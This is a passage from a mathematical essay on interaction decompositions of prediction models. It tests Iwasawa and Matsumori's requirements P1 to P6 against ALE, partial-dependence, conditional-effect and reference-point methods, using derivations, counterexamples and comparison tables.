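for all values $a$ and $b$, with any other features held fixed. This is true exactly when $g$ is a sum of a part without $x_1$ and a part without $x_2$. In general, $\partial g/\partial x_J=0$ exactly when $g$ is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in $J$. P2 requires that such a function have no component for $J$. If $J$ is a single feature, this means that a model that ignores $x_1$ must have no main effect of $x_1$.

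Conditional averaging breaks P2. Apply the recipe of classical functional ANOVA to the two correlated features, averaging over cases with the given values and subtracting the lower-order components. For the model $f=x_2$ this gives

$$f_\emptyset=0,\qquad f_1=0.8x_1,\qquad f_2=x_2,\qquad f_{12}=-0.8x_1.$$

The model ignores $x_1$, yet it gets a main effect of $x_1$ and an interaction.

P3 requires that a function of $x_J$ alone be the sum of its components for $J$ and the subsets of $J$. If a model with ten features uses only $x_1$ and $x_2$, then the constant, two main effects and one interaction must add up to it. Without P3, components can add up to $f$ and still be worthless, because the highest-order component can offset every error in the others. With ten features, that component is a ten-feature interaction, which nobody plots. P3 prevents this for a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ because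 the required sum leaves out the ten-feature component.

In ALE the remainder that Apley and Zhu use as the top component is harmless, because the general recursion gives the same result.

Maximum interpretation decomposition (MID), a later method by Iwasawa himself, breaks both P3 and P2. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) describes software for MID, which finds the best squared-error approximation to $f$ using components up to a chosen order $m$. It sets the components of order $m+1$ to $d-1$ to zero, so everything the approximation misses goes into the top component. For example, let $f=x_1x_2$ in a model with three independent, mean-zero features, and let $m=1$. The best sum of main effects is zero, so MID classifies $x_1x_2$ as a three-feature interaction, although it does not involve $x_3$.

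This does little harm in MID, which is meant to give a readable approximation. Asashiba and colleagues report the leftover as a share of the predictions' variance and do not interpret it as an interaction. In their example, a neural network with ten features, the main effects and pairs leave 0.12 percent of the variance unexplained on the training data and 0.53 percent on test data, so it hardly matters which component contains the leftover. Their paper does not mention the six requirements. Iwasawa and Matsumori's paper on MID was still forthcoming in 2026, according to the package's documentation on CRAN, the main archive for R software.

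P3 does not exclude superfluous components, despite the word "lean". Conditional averaging satisfies P3 but still produces them. For $f=x_2$, the constant and the main effect of $x_2$ add up to $x_2$, as P3 requires, and the two unwanted components, $0.8x_1$ and $-0.8x_1$, cancel. P3 ensures only that the necessary components add up to the function, so P2 is needed to make the others vanish.

Together, P1, P2 and P3 imply additive recovery. Suppose $f=g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_d(x_d)$. By P2, only $g_1$ contributes to the main effect of $x_1$, so $\mathcal{H}_1(f)=\mathcal{H}_1(g_1)$. By P3, $g_1=\mathcal{H}_\emptyset(g_1)+\mathcal{H}_1(g_1)$, and by P1 the first term is the mean of $g_1$. The main effect is therefore $g_1(x_1)-\mathbb{E}[g_1(X_1)]$. Apley and Zhu proved this for ALE from its definition, but this argument works for any method that meets P1 to P3.

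### P4 and P5: decomposing a component again

When the component for $J$ is decomposed again, P4 requires the new component for $J$ to equal the original, and P5 requires that there be no other components. Iwasawa and Matsumori call both properties natural, arguing that a decomposition should produce indivisible parts.

Conditional averaging violates both properties. It gave $f=x_2$ the interaction $-0.8x_1$. Decomposing that interaction gives a new interaction of $0.64x_2$, and decomposing again gives $-0.512x_1$. The first interaction also has a main effect of $-0.8x_1$, where P5 requires zero.

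A method can meet P4 and still break P5. For example, some people treat a two-feature partial dependence plot as the interaction. In a model with only two features, that plot shows $f$ itself, so the supposed interaction, after centering, is $f$ minus its mean. Decomposing this function again returns it unchanged, as P4 requires, but for $f=x_1+x_2$ it consists entirely of main effects, which breaks P5.

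Indivisibility isn't a very strong reason by itself, since nobody decomposes a model twice in practice. P2 and P4 together give a better one. Suppose the features in $J$ have no joint effect in the component $\mathcal{H}_J(g)$. Decomposing that component again gives zero for $J$ by P2 and the component itself by P4, so the component must be zero. An interaction term for two features can therefore never be only a main effect, as $-0.8x_1$ was. This matters to anyone who uses the size of $f_{12}$ to judge whether two features interact.

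### Which requirements follow from the others?

The list is longer than it needs to be. Iwasawa and Matsumori point out that P5 makes half of P1 redundant. If $\mathcal{H}_\emptyset$ is the mean, then $\mathcal{H}_\emptyset\circ\mathcal{H}_J=0$ already means that the other components average zero. They also derive P4 from P3 and P5. The function $\mathcal{H}_J(g)$ depends only on $x_J$, so P3 applies to it:

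$$\mathcal{H}_J(g)=\sum_{J'\subseteq J}\mathcal{H}_{J'}\circ\mathcal{H}_J(g)=\mathcal{H}_J\circ\mathcal{H}_J(g).$$

The second step uses P5, which removes every term except the one with $J'=J$.

P2 follows from P3 and P5 as well, although Iwasawa and Matsumori list it separately and do not remark on this. Suppose the features in $J$ have no joint effect in $g$. Then $g$ is a sum of functions $g_K(x_K)$, where each set $K$ lacks at least one feature in $J$. By P3, each $g_K$ is the sum of its components for the subsets of $K$. Now apply $\mathcal{H}_J$:

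$$\mathcal{H}_J(g_K)=\sum_{K'\subseteq K}\mathcal{H}_J\circ\mathcal{H}_{K'}(g_K)=0.$$

Every term is zero by P5, because $J$ is not a subset of $K$ and so never equals $K'$. Summing over all $g_K$ gives $\mathcal{H}_J(g)=0$, which is P2.

Both premises, P3 and P5, are necessary. Conditional averaging meets P3 but not P5, and it breaks P2 and P4. MID with $m=1$ and three independent features meets P5, because the best fit removes the main effects from the leftover, but it breaks P3 and P2. P5 without P3 doesn't imply P4 either. If we halve every component except the constant in a method that meets the whole list, P5 still holds, but P4 fails because decomposing a component again halves it again.

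The six requirements therefore reduce to four: P3, P5, P6 and the requirement that the constant is the mean. The longer list is still useful because P2 is easier to understand than P5 and often easier to check. For methods that subtract lower-order components by the same recursion as ALE, P2 and P3 together imply P5, and this implication is the basis of Iwasawa and Matsumori's theorem for constructing new methods.

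The two correlated features show how much freedom P1 to P5 leave. A main effect of $x_1$ has mean zero, so it can only be a multiple of $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$. By P2, the interaction of $c_0+c_1x_1+c_2x_2+c_3x_1x_2$ comes entirely from the last term. By P3, the interaction of $x_1x_2$ differs from $x_1x_2$ only by a constant and main effects. Since the mean of $x_1x_2$ is 0.8, the interaction must be

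$$\mathcal{H}_{12}(x_1x_2)=x_1x_2+\alpha x_1+\beta x_2-0.8$$

for some numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The main effects of $x_1x_2$ are then $-\alpha x_1$ and $-\beta x_2$. Any choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ meets P1 to P5. For instance, if we decompose the interaction again, the main effect of $x_1$ is $-\alpha x_1$ from the product plus $\alpha x_1$ from the second term, which is zero.

### P6: agreement with partial dependence

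P6 limits this freedom when the features are independent. In that case, averaging $x_1x_2$ over $x_2$ with $x_1$ held fixed gives zero, so $x_1x_2$ cannot have main effects, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must both be zero.

Iwasawa and Matsumori concede that P6 is stronger than the other requirements and that its necessity is "debatable". They include it to exclude "senseless" decompositions, and give one example:

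$$f_J(x_J)=f(x_J,0)-\mathbb{E}[f(X_J,0)],$$

where the features outside $J$ are fixed at zero. In the first version of the paper, *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024), they had only said that such decompositions do not seem to make much sense.

As printed in both versions, the example does not support P6, because P2 already excludes it. The example's formula never subtracts the lower-order effects. With two features, the component for the pair is $f$ minus its mean, so even the additive function $x_1+x_2$ would have an interaction.

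Iwasawa and Matsumori presumably had in mind the version that subtracts the lower-order effects. That version meets P1 to P5, so only P6 excludes it. But later in the paper they propose the same method with a representative value of each feature, such as its mean or median, in place of zero. They recommend exploring such alternatives and suggest that a representative value can reveal things that averaging hides. Zero is a bad reference value for many features, but that doesn't make the method senseless.

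Suppose $f=x_1x_2^2$, where the features are independent and each takes the whole numbers from 0 to 10 equally often. Fixing $x_2$ at its mean of 5 gives the main effect of $x_1$ a slope of 25, which is the effect of $x_1$ in a typical case. Averaging over $x_2$ instead gives a slope of 35, the average effect over all cases, because the mean of $x_2^2$ is 35. P6 allows only the slope of 35, but an analyst who wants to explain how a prediction differs from that for a standard customer could reasonably prefer the slope of 25.

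P6 therefore assumes that partial dependence is right when features are independent. In that case, P6 determines every component. Setting $J=\emptyset$ gives the constant, single features then give the main effects, and successively larger sets give the interactions, as in classical functional ANOVA. That decomposition meets P1 to P5, so those five requirements add no constraints beyond P6 when features are independent.

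Despite its name, "consistency with PD", P6 does not favor partial dependence over conditional averaging or ALE, because all three lead to the same components when features are independent. It does exclude methods that use a reference value, or any other summary, instead of the average. Averaging uses all the data and, under independence, gives components whose variances add up to the variance of $f$. These are good reasons to prefer one kind of main effect, but a method can separate main effects from interactions consistently without using the average.

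The more serious weakness of P6 is that it places no constraint on a method when the features are dependent, which is the case that distinguishes ALE from its rivals. In the example with two features, we could set $\beta=0$ and let $\alpha$ be five times the correlation. When the features are independent, $\alpha$ is zero and the method agrees with partial dependence. At a correlation of 0.8, $\alpha$ is 4, and the product is split as

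$$x_1x_2=0.8-4x_1+(x_1x_2+4x_1-0.8).$$

The product is always $+1$ or $-1$, but this method gives it a main effect of $\pm4$ and an interaction that goes down to $-5.8$. The method works much like the absurd rule that satisfied the conditions of Apley and Zhu's theorem, and it meets all six requirements. The requirements can therefore rule out certain errors, such as a main effect for a feature that the model ignores, but they do not guarantee sensible main effects for a model with interactions.

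## How are methods with these properties built, and how far do they disagree?

Checking the requirements directly is laborious, because several of them concern operators applied to the output of other operators. Iwasawa and Matsumori prove that it is enough to check the raw effects $\mathcal{L}_J$, which are much easier to inspect. If they satisfy two or three mild conditions, the recursion already used for ALE turns them into a method that meets the requirements.

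### The construction theorem

Each non-empty set $J$ of features has a linear operator $\mathcal{L}_J$ that turns any function into a function of $x_J$. Each condition below is a weaker version of the requirement with the same number. As before, the features in $J$ have no joint effect in a function if that function is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one feature in $J$.

- P2$^*$: If the features in $J$ have no joint effect in $g$, they have none in $\mathcal{L}_J(g)$.
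- P3$^*$: If $g$ depends only on $x_J$, the features in $J$ have no joint effect in the difference $\mathcal{L}_J(g)-g$.
- P6$^*$: If all features are independent, the features in $J$ have no joint effect in the difference between $\mathcal{L}_J(g)$ and the partial dependence of $g$ on $x_J$.

Now define the components by

$$\mathcal{H}_\emptyset=\mathbb{E},\qquad \mathcal{H}_J=\Big(I-\sum_{J'\subset J}\mathcal{H}_{J'}\Big)\circ\mathcal{L}_J.$$

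If P2$^*$ and P3$^*$ hold, the method meets P1 to P5. If P6$^*$ holds as well, it meets all six requirements and is an ID.

The conditions are lenient because they ignore lower-order errors. For a pair, $\mathcal{L}_{12}(g)$ may be off by any function of $x_1$ plus any function of $x_2$. The conditions still exclude some raw effects. Setting every raw effect to zero satisfies P2$^*$ but violates P3$^*$. The conditional average violates P2$^*$, although it satisfies P3$^*$, because the average of $x_2$ given $x_1$ depends on $x_1$ when the features are correlated.

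Iwasawa and Matsumori also show that the conditions are necessary, so this recursion cannot turn the conditional average into a method that meets P1 to P5. The recursion can produce every method that does meet them, because if we use such a method's finished operators $\mathcal{H}_J$ as the raw ones, it returns them unchanged.

### Why the subtraction works

The proof starts with single features and moves up to larger sets. If $g$ does not depend on $x_j$, P2$^*$ makes $\mathcal{L}_j(g)$ a constant, and subtracting the mean leaves zero, as P2 requires. If $g$ depends only on $x_j$, P3$^*$ makes $\mathcal{L}_j(g)$ equal to $g$ plus a constant. The main effect is then $g-\mathbb{E}[g]$, which gives P3.

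For a larger set $J$, we assume that P2 and P3 hold for all its proper subsets. The proof needs one lemma: if $h$ is a function of $x_J$ in which the features in $J$ have no joint effect, then the lower-order components of $h$ add up to $h$. Such an $h$ is a sum of functions of fewer features. By P3, each of these functions is the sum of its own components, and by P2 no other set contributes anything.

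Suppose first that the features in $J$ have no joint effect in $g$. Then P2$^*$ implies that they have none in $\mathcal{L}_J(g)$ either, so $\mathcal{L}_J(g)$ equals the sum of its lower-order components. The recursion subtracts these components and leaves zero, so P2 holds for $J$.

Suppose instead that $g$ depends only on $x_J$. By P3$^*$, $\mathcal{L}_J(g)=g+h$, where $h$ is a function of the kind in the lemma. Then

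$$\mathcal{H}_J(g)=g+h-\sum_{J'\subset J}\mathcal{H}_{J'}(g)-\sum_{J'\subset J}\mathcal{H}_{J'}(h)=g-\sum_{J'\subset J}\mathcal{H}_{J'}(g).$$

The last sum in the middle equals $h$, so the error in the raw effect cancels. Moving the remaining sum to the left gives P3 for $J$.

For P5, if $J'$ is not a subset of $J$, P2 gives $\mathcal{H}_{J'}\circ\mathcal{H}_J=0$. If $J'$ is a proper subset of $J$, applying $\mathcal{H}_{J'}$ to the recursion removes every subtracted term except the one containing $\mathcal{H}_{J'}\circ\mathcal{H}_{J'}=\mathcal{H}_{J'}$, because P4 and P5 already hold for the smaller sets. This leaves $(\mathcal{H}_{J'}-\mathcal{H}_{J'})\circ\mathcal{L}_J=0$. P4 then follows from P3 and P5, and the recursion always satisfies P1.

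To prove P6, suppose the features are independent. P6$^*$ and the lemma allow us to replace $\mathcal{L}_J(g)$ with the partial dependence of $g$ without changing $\mathcal{H}_J(g)$. The recursion then produces the classical functional ANOVA, as P6 requires.

### Checking ALE

ALE averages the mixed derivative of $g$ over cases with the same $x_J$ and integrates the result. If the features in $J$ have no joint effect in $g$, the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, so the raw effect is zero and P2$^*$ holds.

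If $g$ depends only on $x_J$, all cases with the same $x_J$ have the same mixed derivative, so averaging changes nothing. Integrating then recovers $g$, apart from terms for the lower edges. For a pair of features with lower edges $a$ and $b$, these terms are $-g(a,x_2)-g(x_1,b)+g(a,b)$. Each depends on at most one of the two features, so P3$^*$ holds.

If the features are independent, conditioning on $x_J$ does not change the distribution of the others, so ALE averages the mixed derivative over their marginal distribution. If we can exchange averaging and differentiation, this average equals the mixed derivative of the partial dependence. ALE and partial dependence can therefore differ only by terms without a joint effect, which is P6$^*$.

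Iwasawa and Matsumori check this only for smooth functions. The finite-difference version of ALE, which applies to trees, also passes the check wherever its limits exist, because for a function of $x_J$ alone, the differences across neighboring cells add up to the function minus its values at the lower edges, except possibly exactly at a jump. Apley and Zhu had proved the counterparts of P4 and P5 from the details of ALE's operators, but with the theorem, both follow from the first two checks.

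### Other raw effects

Each method below puts a different raw effect into the same recursion. The reference values $r_j$ are fixed numbers, such as the mean or median of each feature.

| Method | Raw effect of one feature | Meets |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | Accumulated average slope | P1 to P6 |
| PD-based proper | Partial dependence | P1 to P6 |
| Conditional effect (CE) | Average change from $r_j$ to $x_j$ among cases with that $x_j$ | P1 to P6 |
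| Reference point (RP) | Prediction with all other features at their reference values | P1 to P5 |
| Polynomial | The terms that contain only $x_j$ | P1 to P5, for polynomials |
| Hybrid of ALE and RP | As ALE, but as RP for two or more features | P1 to P5 |

**PD-based proper.** Partial dependence leaves a function of $x_J$ unchanged, and averaging over other features cannot create a joint effect. Both conditions are therefore met, and P6$^*$ holds trivially. For a pair, the recursion gives

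$$f_{jl}(x_j,x_l)=\mathrm{PD}_{jl}(x_j,x_l)-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PD}_{jl}(x_j,X_l)]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PD}_{jl}(X_j,x_l)]-c_{jl},$$

where the constant $c_{jl}$ makes the mean zero. The two subtracted functions are main effects of $\mathrm{PD}_{jl}$, whereas PD-based naive subtracts main effects of $f$.

Averaging over the features outside $J$ as if they were independent of one another gives yet another ID. For $f=x_1x_2x_3$ with standard normal features, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation 0.5, ordinary partial dependence on $x_1$ is $0.5x_1$, while the average that treats $x_2$ and $x_3$ as independent is zero. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) points out that a decomposition built from averages is unique only once the distribution to average over is fixed.

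**Conditional effect.** For one feature, the raw effect is

$$\mathcal{L}_j(f)(x_j)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_j,X_{\setminus j})-f(r_j,X_{\setminus j})\,\big|\,X_j=x_j\big].$$

For larger sets, a difference of differences replaces the single difference. Like ALE, CE compares predictions for the same cases, so any term that does not involve $x_j$ cancels. But CE moves each case all the way from the reference value in one step, whereas ALE moves it only across a narrow bin.

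The function $h(u,z)$, the average prediction when we enter $u$ for $x_j$ in the cases with $X_j=z$, shows what this changes. The CE raw effect is $h(x_j,x_j)-h(r_j,x_j)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial u}(x_j,x_j)+\left[\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}(x_j,x_j)-\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}(r_j,x_j)\right].$$

The first term is the slope of the ALE curve. The bracket is zero if $x_j$ has no interactions. Otherwise it brings back some of the mixing of feature effects that distorts the M plot.

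The same small tree predicts 0 when $x_1$ is below 0.5. Otherwise, it predicts 1 when $x_2$ is below 0.8 and 3 when it is not. The two features are nearly equal in every case. With a reference value of 0.25, the CE curve for $x_1$ jumps by 1 at 0.5 and by 2 at 0.8, although moving $x_1$ across 0.8 changes no prediction. With a reference value of 0.6, only the first jump remains. The ALE curve also has only that jump, and ALE needs no reference value. CE also extrapolates, since it moves a case at $(0.9,0.9)$ to $(0.25,0.9)$, far from the data. Despite these problems, CE meets all six requirements.

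The raw effect in the reference point method (RP) is $f(x_J,r_{\setminus J})$, the prediction with every feature outside $J$ at its reference value. It satisfies P2$^*$ and P3$^*$. It fails P6$^*$ because it does no averaging. Apart from the centering, RP is the same as the "anchored decomposition". *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces that method back at least to work by Sobol′ in 1969 and notes that chemists call it cut-HDMR.

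RP takes little computation because each point on a plot needs only one prediction. Its weakness, which Iwasawa and Matsumori acknowledge, is that the reference values may not occur together in any real case. Even if they do, changing one feature can move the point away from the data. For example, when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in the data and both reference values are 0.5, the curve for $x_1$ includes predictions at points such as $(0.1,0.5)$.

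RP and partial dependence are closely related. *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (Ba, Melnyk and colleagues, 2024) proves that when features are distributed uniformly and independently over a box, each functional ANOVA component is the average of the anchored components over all reference points. In the earlier example $x_1x_2^2$, RP gives $x_1$ a slope of $r_2^2$, and averaging this over all values of $x_2$ gives 35, the partial dependence slope.

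With dependent features, the result depends on whether we average before or after the recursion. Averaging the raw RP effects over reference points drawn from the data gives partial dependence, and applying the recursion to it gives PD-based proper. If we instead apply the recursion for each reference point and then average the resulting components, we get PD-based naive, which is not an ID, even though each of the averaged RP methods meets P1 to P5.

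**Polynomial methods.** If $f$ is a polynomial, one can sort its terms by the features they contain, so that $x_1^2$ goes to the main effect of $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ to the interaction. Iwasawa and Matsumori's second version first rewrites the polynomial in powers of $x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]$. Both versions are special cases of RP. The first uses zero for all reference values, since setting a feature to zero removes every term that contains it, and the second uses the means.

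The theorem's conditions apply to each set $J$ separately, so a hybrid method can use a different raw effect for each set. Iwasawa and Matsumori use ALE for single features and RP for larger sets. The main effects then avoid extrapolation, and the interactions require no values for empty grid cells, but the method no longer meets P6. Replacing RP with partial dependence would restore P6.

For $f=x_1x_2x_3$, where $x_3$ is independent of the other two features and has mean zero, ALE fails to show the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The hybrid of ALE and RP gives $r_3$ times the ALE interaction of $x_1x_2$, so it shows how the pair interacts when $x_3$ equals $r_3$.

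### An older route to the same methods

The construction by Kuo and colleagues, from projections whose order makes no difference, is more than a decade older. The projection $P_j$ removes $x_j$ from a function and leaves functions without $x_j$ unchanged, and the component for $J$ is

$$f_J=\prod_{j\in J}(I-P_j)\prod_{j\notin J}P_j\,f.$$

These components satisfy P5 because two different sets differ in some feature $j$, so applying both operators produces the factor $(I-P_j)P_j=0$. P3 holds because $(I-P_j)$ gives zero on any function that does not depend on $x_j$, so only the components for subsets of $J$ remain. Kuo and colleagues also prove that, for any choice of projections, if a function can be written without terms that contain all the features in $J$, its component for $J$ is zero. This is P2, and they call a decomposition that satisfies it minimal. Centering the components adds P1.

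Conversely, any method that meets P3 to P5 can be built this way, with $P_j$ defined as the sum of all operators $\mathcal{H}_J$ whose set $J$ does not contain $j$. By P3, $P_j$ leaves functions that do not depend on $x_j$ unchanged. By P4 and P5, applying $P_j$ and $P_l$ in either order keeps exactly the components that contain neither feature. Putting these projections into the formula returns the original $\mathcal{H}_J$.

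The two constructions therefore cover the same methods, but the newer theorem is more convenient because ALE's raw effects are easy to write down, while its projections are hard to guess. For example, for $x_1x_2$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, the projection that removes $x_2$ gives $\rho(x_1^2+1)/2$.

### One product, several main effects

This product also shows how far the methods disagree. All of them give the constant $\rho$.

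For PD-based proper, averaging $x_1x_2$ over $X_2$ with $x_1$ held fixed gives zero. ALE gives $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2-1)$, as derived earlier. For CE, the raw effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1X_2-r_1X_2\mid X_1=x_1]=(x_1-r_1)\,\rho x_1,$$

which becomes $\rho(x_1^2-1)$ after centering if $r_1=0$. For RP, the raw effect is $x_1r_2$, so the main effect is zero with reference 0 and $x_1$ with reference 1.

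The interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the constant and both main effects. For $\rho=0.5$, the last two columns show the split at the point $(2,2)$, where $f=4$ and the constant is 0.5:

| Method | Main effect of $x_1$ | Interaction | Each main effect at $(2,2)$ | Interaction at $(2,2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-based proper; RP, reference 0 | $0$ | $x_1x_2-0.5$ | 0 | 3.5 |
| ALE | $0.25(x_1^2-1)$ | $x_1x_2-0.25(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ | 0.75 | 2 |
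| CE, reference 0 | $0.5(x_1^2-1)$ | $x_1x_2-0.5(x_1^2+x_2^2)+0.5$ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| RP, reference 1 | $x_1$ | $x_1x_2-x_1-x_2-0.5$ | 2 | −0.5 |

PD-based proper, ALE and CE meet all six requirements, yet they put the interaction at this point anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5.

The CE main effect is twice the ALE main effect. Since the product is zero when $x_1=0$, subtracting the prediction at the reference value changes nothing, and CE reduces to the centered M plot, which double-counts what the features share. When $\rho$ is close to 1 and the product is almost $x_1^2$, CE assigns the full square to each main effect, so its interaction term must subtract one square.

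Normally distributed features violate Iwasawa and Matsumori's assumption that features have bounded ranges and functions are bounded. The proof still works here because its algebra only requires that the averages exist, and in this example they all do. Truncating the normal distributions at ten standard deviations would restore the bounded ranges and leave the results practically unchanged.

### What every ID has in common

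All the interactions in the table contain $x_1x_2$ and differ only by functions of one feature. More generally, P2 and P3 alone imply that ALE recovers the highest-order components up to functions of fewer features, so all IDs agree on those components to the same extent.

With two features, this means that all IDs agree on every difference of differences, which is how much one feature changes the effect of the other between two given points. In the product, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 2 increases the prediction by 4 when $x_2=2$ and by 0 when $x_2=0$. The difference is 4, and every interaction in the table gives this number. For ALE, the values at the four corners combine to $2-(-1)-(-1)+0=4$.

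IDs also agree on which components must be zero. Ba and colleagues represent a function by a graph with one node per feature and an edge between two features if the function's mixed derivative with respect to them is not zero everywhere. A component can be non-zero only if every pair of its features is joined by an edge. For $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_4$, only the constant, the four main effects and the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ can be non-zero, which is 7 of 16 components. Their result is about minimal decompositions, and it carries over to IDs through P2.

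The methods can still disagree about which of the permitted components are present. Consider $f=x_1x_2x_3$ again, now with all three variables standard normal, a correlation of 0.5 between $x_1$ and $x_3$, and $x_2$ independent of both. PD-based proper finds no pair interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, because $x_3$ averages to zero, but ALE gives them the interaction $0.25(x_1^2-1)x_2$, because $x_3$ tends to rise with $x_1$. Both answers are consistent with all six requirements. When a model contains higher-order interactions, a ranking of pairs by interaction size can therefore depend on the choice of ID.

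### What is left to choose

An ID amounts to a choice, for each set $J$, of the collection $W_J$ of functions of $x_J$ that count as pure interactions. $W_J$ must be closed under addition and scalar multiplication, and there must be exactly one way to write any function of $x_J$ as a member of $W_J$ plus functions of fewer features.

These collections determine the decomposition. We split off the part of $f$ that lies in $W_D$, split the remaining functions of fewer features in the same way, and continue down to the constant. The resulting method meets P2 to P5. It also meets P1 if all members of $W_J$ have mean zero. Conversely, the functions that an ID's operator $\mathcal{H}_J$ can return form a collection of this kind.

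Methods can differ only for sets of two or more features, because P1 requires all functions with mean zero for a single feature. The table gives each method's rule for a function $w(x_1,x_2)$ with mean zero in a model with two features. The same rule must also hold with the features exchanged.

| Method | $w$ is a pure interaction if, for every $x_1$, |
|---|---|
| PD-based proper | its average over all values of $X_2$ is the same |
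| ALE | its average slope in $x_1$, among cases with that $x_1$, is zero |
| CE | its average change from $r_1$ to $x_1$, among cases with that $x_1$, is zero |
| RP | $w(x_1,r_2)$ is the same |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | its average among cases with that $x_1$ is zero |

The last method, whose status as an ID is disputed, requires hierarchical orthogonality, meaning that a component is uncorrelated with every function of a proper subset of its features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes its pure interactions explicitly, for features in a box whose joint density is bounded and stays away from zero. The construction multiplies one polynomial for each feature in $J$ and divides the product by the joint density of those features. When we average the result over one feature with the others held fixed, the joint density cancels, leaving only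 that feature's polynomial to integrate, and each polynomial is chosen to integrate to zero.

These rules give the interaction in $x_1x_2$ directly. Every method so far gives it the form $x_1x_2-c(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ plus a constant, except that CE and RP with non-zero reference values add linear terms. The rule determines $c$. For ALE, the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2-2cx_1$, which averages to $(\rho-2c)x_1$, and setting this average to zero gives $c=\rho/2$. Generalized functional ANOVA sets the conditional average of the interaction itself to zero, which gives $c=\rho/(1+\rho^2)$. Bastian and Rabitz (2018) report the same coefficient in *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*. At $\rho=0.5$, this coefficient is 0.4, between the values for ALE and CE.

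### How well do the main effects reproduce the model?

People who plot only main effects might want the ones most informative about the model's predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure this by adding up a method's curves without fitting any weights and checking how much of the variance in the model's predictions the sum reproduces on new data. They prove that the sum of partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary when features are independent. It need not be the best when features are dependent. On 13 real data sets, they compared partial dependence with ALE and with curves derived from SHAP and LIME, two methods that explain individual predictions. The alternative reproduced the model better than partial dependence in 48 percent of the cases.

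For the product of two normal features we can calculate the same score exactly. It is 1 for a perfect reproduction and 0 for predicting the mean every time:

| Method | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| PD-based proper; RP, reference 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| CE, reference 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| RP, reference 1 | −2.4 | −2.2 |

With two features, generalized functional ANOVA always scores highest, because its interaction is uncorrelated with every function of one feature, so no other main effects could explain more. CE scores slightly higher than ALE at a correlation of 0.5, but its double counting lowers its score more as the correlation rises, and ALE overtakes it at about 0.58. RP with reference 1 scores worse than predicting the mean, although it meets P1 to P5.

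Main effects score best when they absorb as much of the interaction as possible, and the score is based only on cases like those in the data. At $\rho=0.8$ and the point $(2,-2)$, the ALE constant and main effects add up to 3.2, while the model predicts $-4$. Partial dependence gives 0.8, which is closer. Such points are rare when the correlation is high, so they hardly affect the score, but they matter to someone who wants to know what the model predicts there.

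## Does partial dependence isolate interactions?

Iwasawa and Matsumori prove that the method they call PD-based naive is not an interaction decomposition (ID). The method subtracts the partial dependence functions of the single features from $\mathrm{PD}_{jl}$, the partial dependence on two features, which is the obvious way to isolate the interaction.

### The obvious subtraction

PD-based naive takes the average prediction as the constant. For every other set $J$ it subtracts the components it has already found:

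$$f^*_J(x_J)=\mathrm{PD}_J(x_J)-\sum_{\emptyset\neq J'\subset J}f^*_{J'}(x_{J'})-c_J,$$

where the number $c_J$ makes the mean zero. For a pair this is $\mathrm{PD}_{jl}-\mathrm{PD}_j-\mathrm{PD}_l$ plus a constant. PD-based proper subtracts the main effects of $\mathrm{PD}_{jl}$ instead.

The naive method meets the first three requirements. Centering ensures P1. For P3, rearranging the definition shows that the components for $J$ and its subsets sum to $\mathrm{PD}_J$ plus a constant. If a function $g$ depends only on $x_J$, its partial dependence on $x_J$ is $g$ itself, and the constants cancel.

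P2 takes a little more work. Write $X_r$ for the features other than $x_j$ and $x_l$. Apart from a constant, the naive interaction of the pair is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_j,x_l,X_r)-f(x_j,X_l,X_r)-f(X_j,x_l,X_r)+f(X_j,X_l,X_r)\big].$$

The naive interaction takes each case in the data as a reference point, computes a difference of differences from it, and averages the results. If the two features have no joint effect, the difference of differences is zero for every case, so the average is zero. Larger sets of features need one more difference for each added feature. A nonzero naive interaction therefore always means that the features interact in $f$.

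### A three-feature counterexample

Iwasawa and Matsumori show with the product $f=x_1x_2x_3$ that P4 and P5 fail. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and set

$$X_1=U,\qquad X_2=U+V,\qquad X_3=W.$$

The first two features are correlated, with $\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]=1$, and the third is independent of both.

The partial dependence on $x_3$ is $x_3\,\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]=x_3$. All other partial dependence functions of one or two features are zero. For example, $\mathrm{PD}_{13}=x_1x_3\,\mathbb{E}[X_2]=0$. The naive interaction of $x_1$ and $x_3$ is therefore

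$$f^*_{13}=\mathrm{PD}_{13}-\mathrm{PD}_1-\mathrm{PD}_3=0-0-x_3=-x_3,$$

which does not depend on $x_1$ at all.

Decomposing $-x_3$ again gives a main effect of $-x_3$ and no interaction, because it is a function of $x_3$ alone. P4 requires the second decomposition to return the interaction unchanged, and P5 requires the main effect to be zero.

The table compares the naive components with those of the proper PD-based decomposition and of ALE. The ALE column assumes that $U$ and $V$ are normal, because ALE depends on how the average of one feature changes with the other. Here $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x_1]=x_1$ and $\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_2=x_2]=x_2/2$.

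| Component | PD-based naive | PD-based proper | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{3\}$ | $x_3$ | $x_3$ | $x_3$ |
| $\{1,3\}$ | $-x_3$ | $0$ | $x_3(x_1^2-1)/2$ |
| $\{2,3\}$ | $-x_3$ | $0$ | $x_3(x_2^2-2)/4$ |
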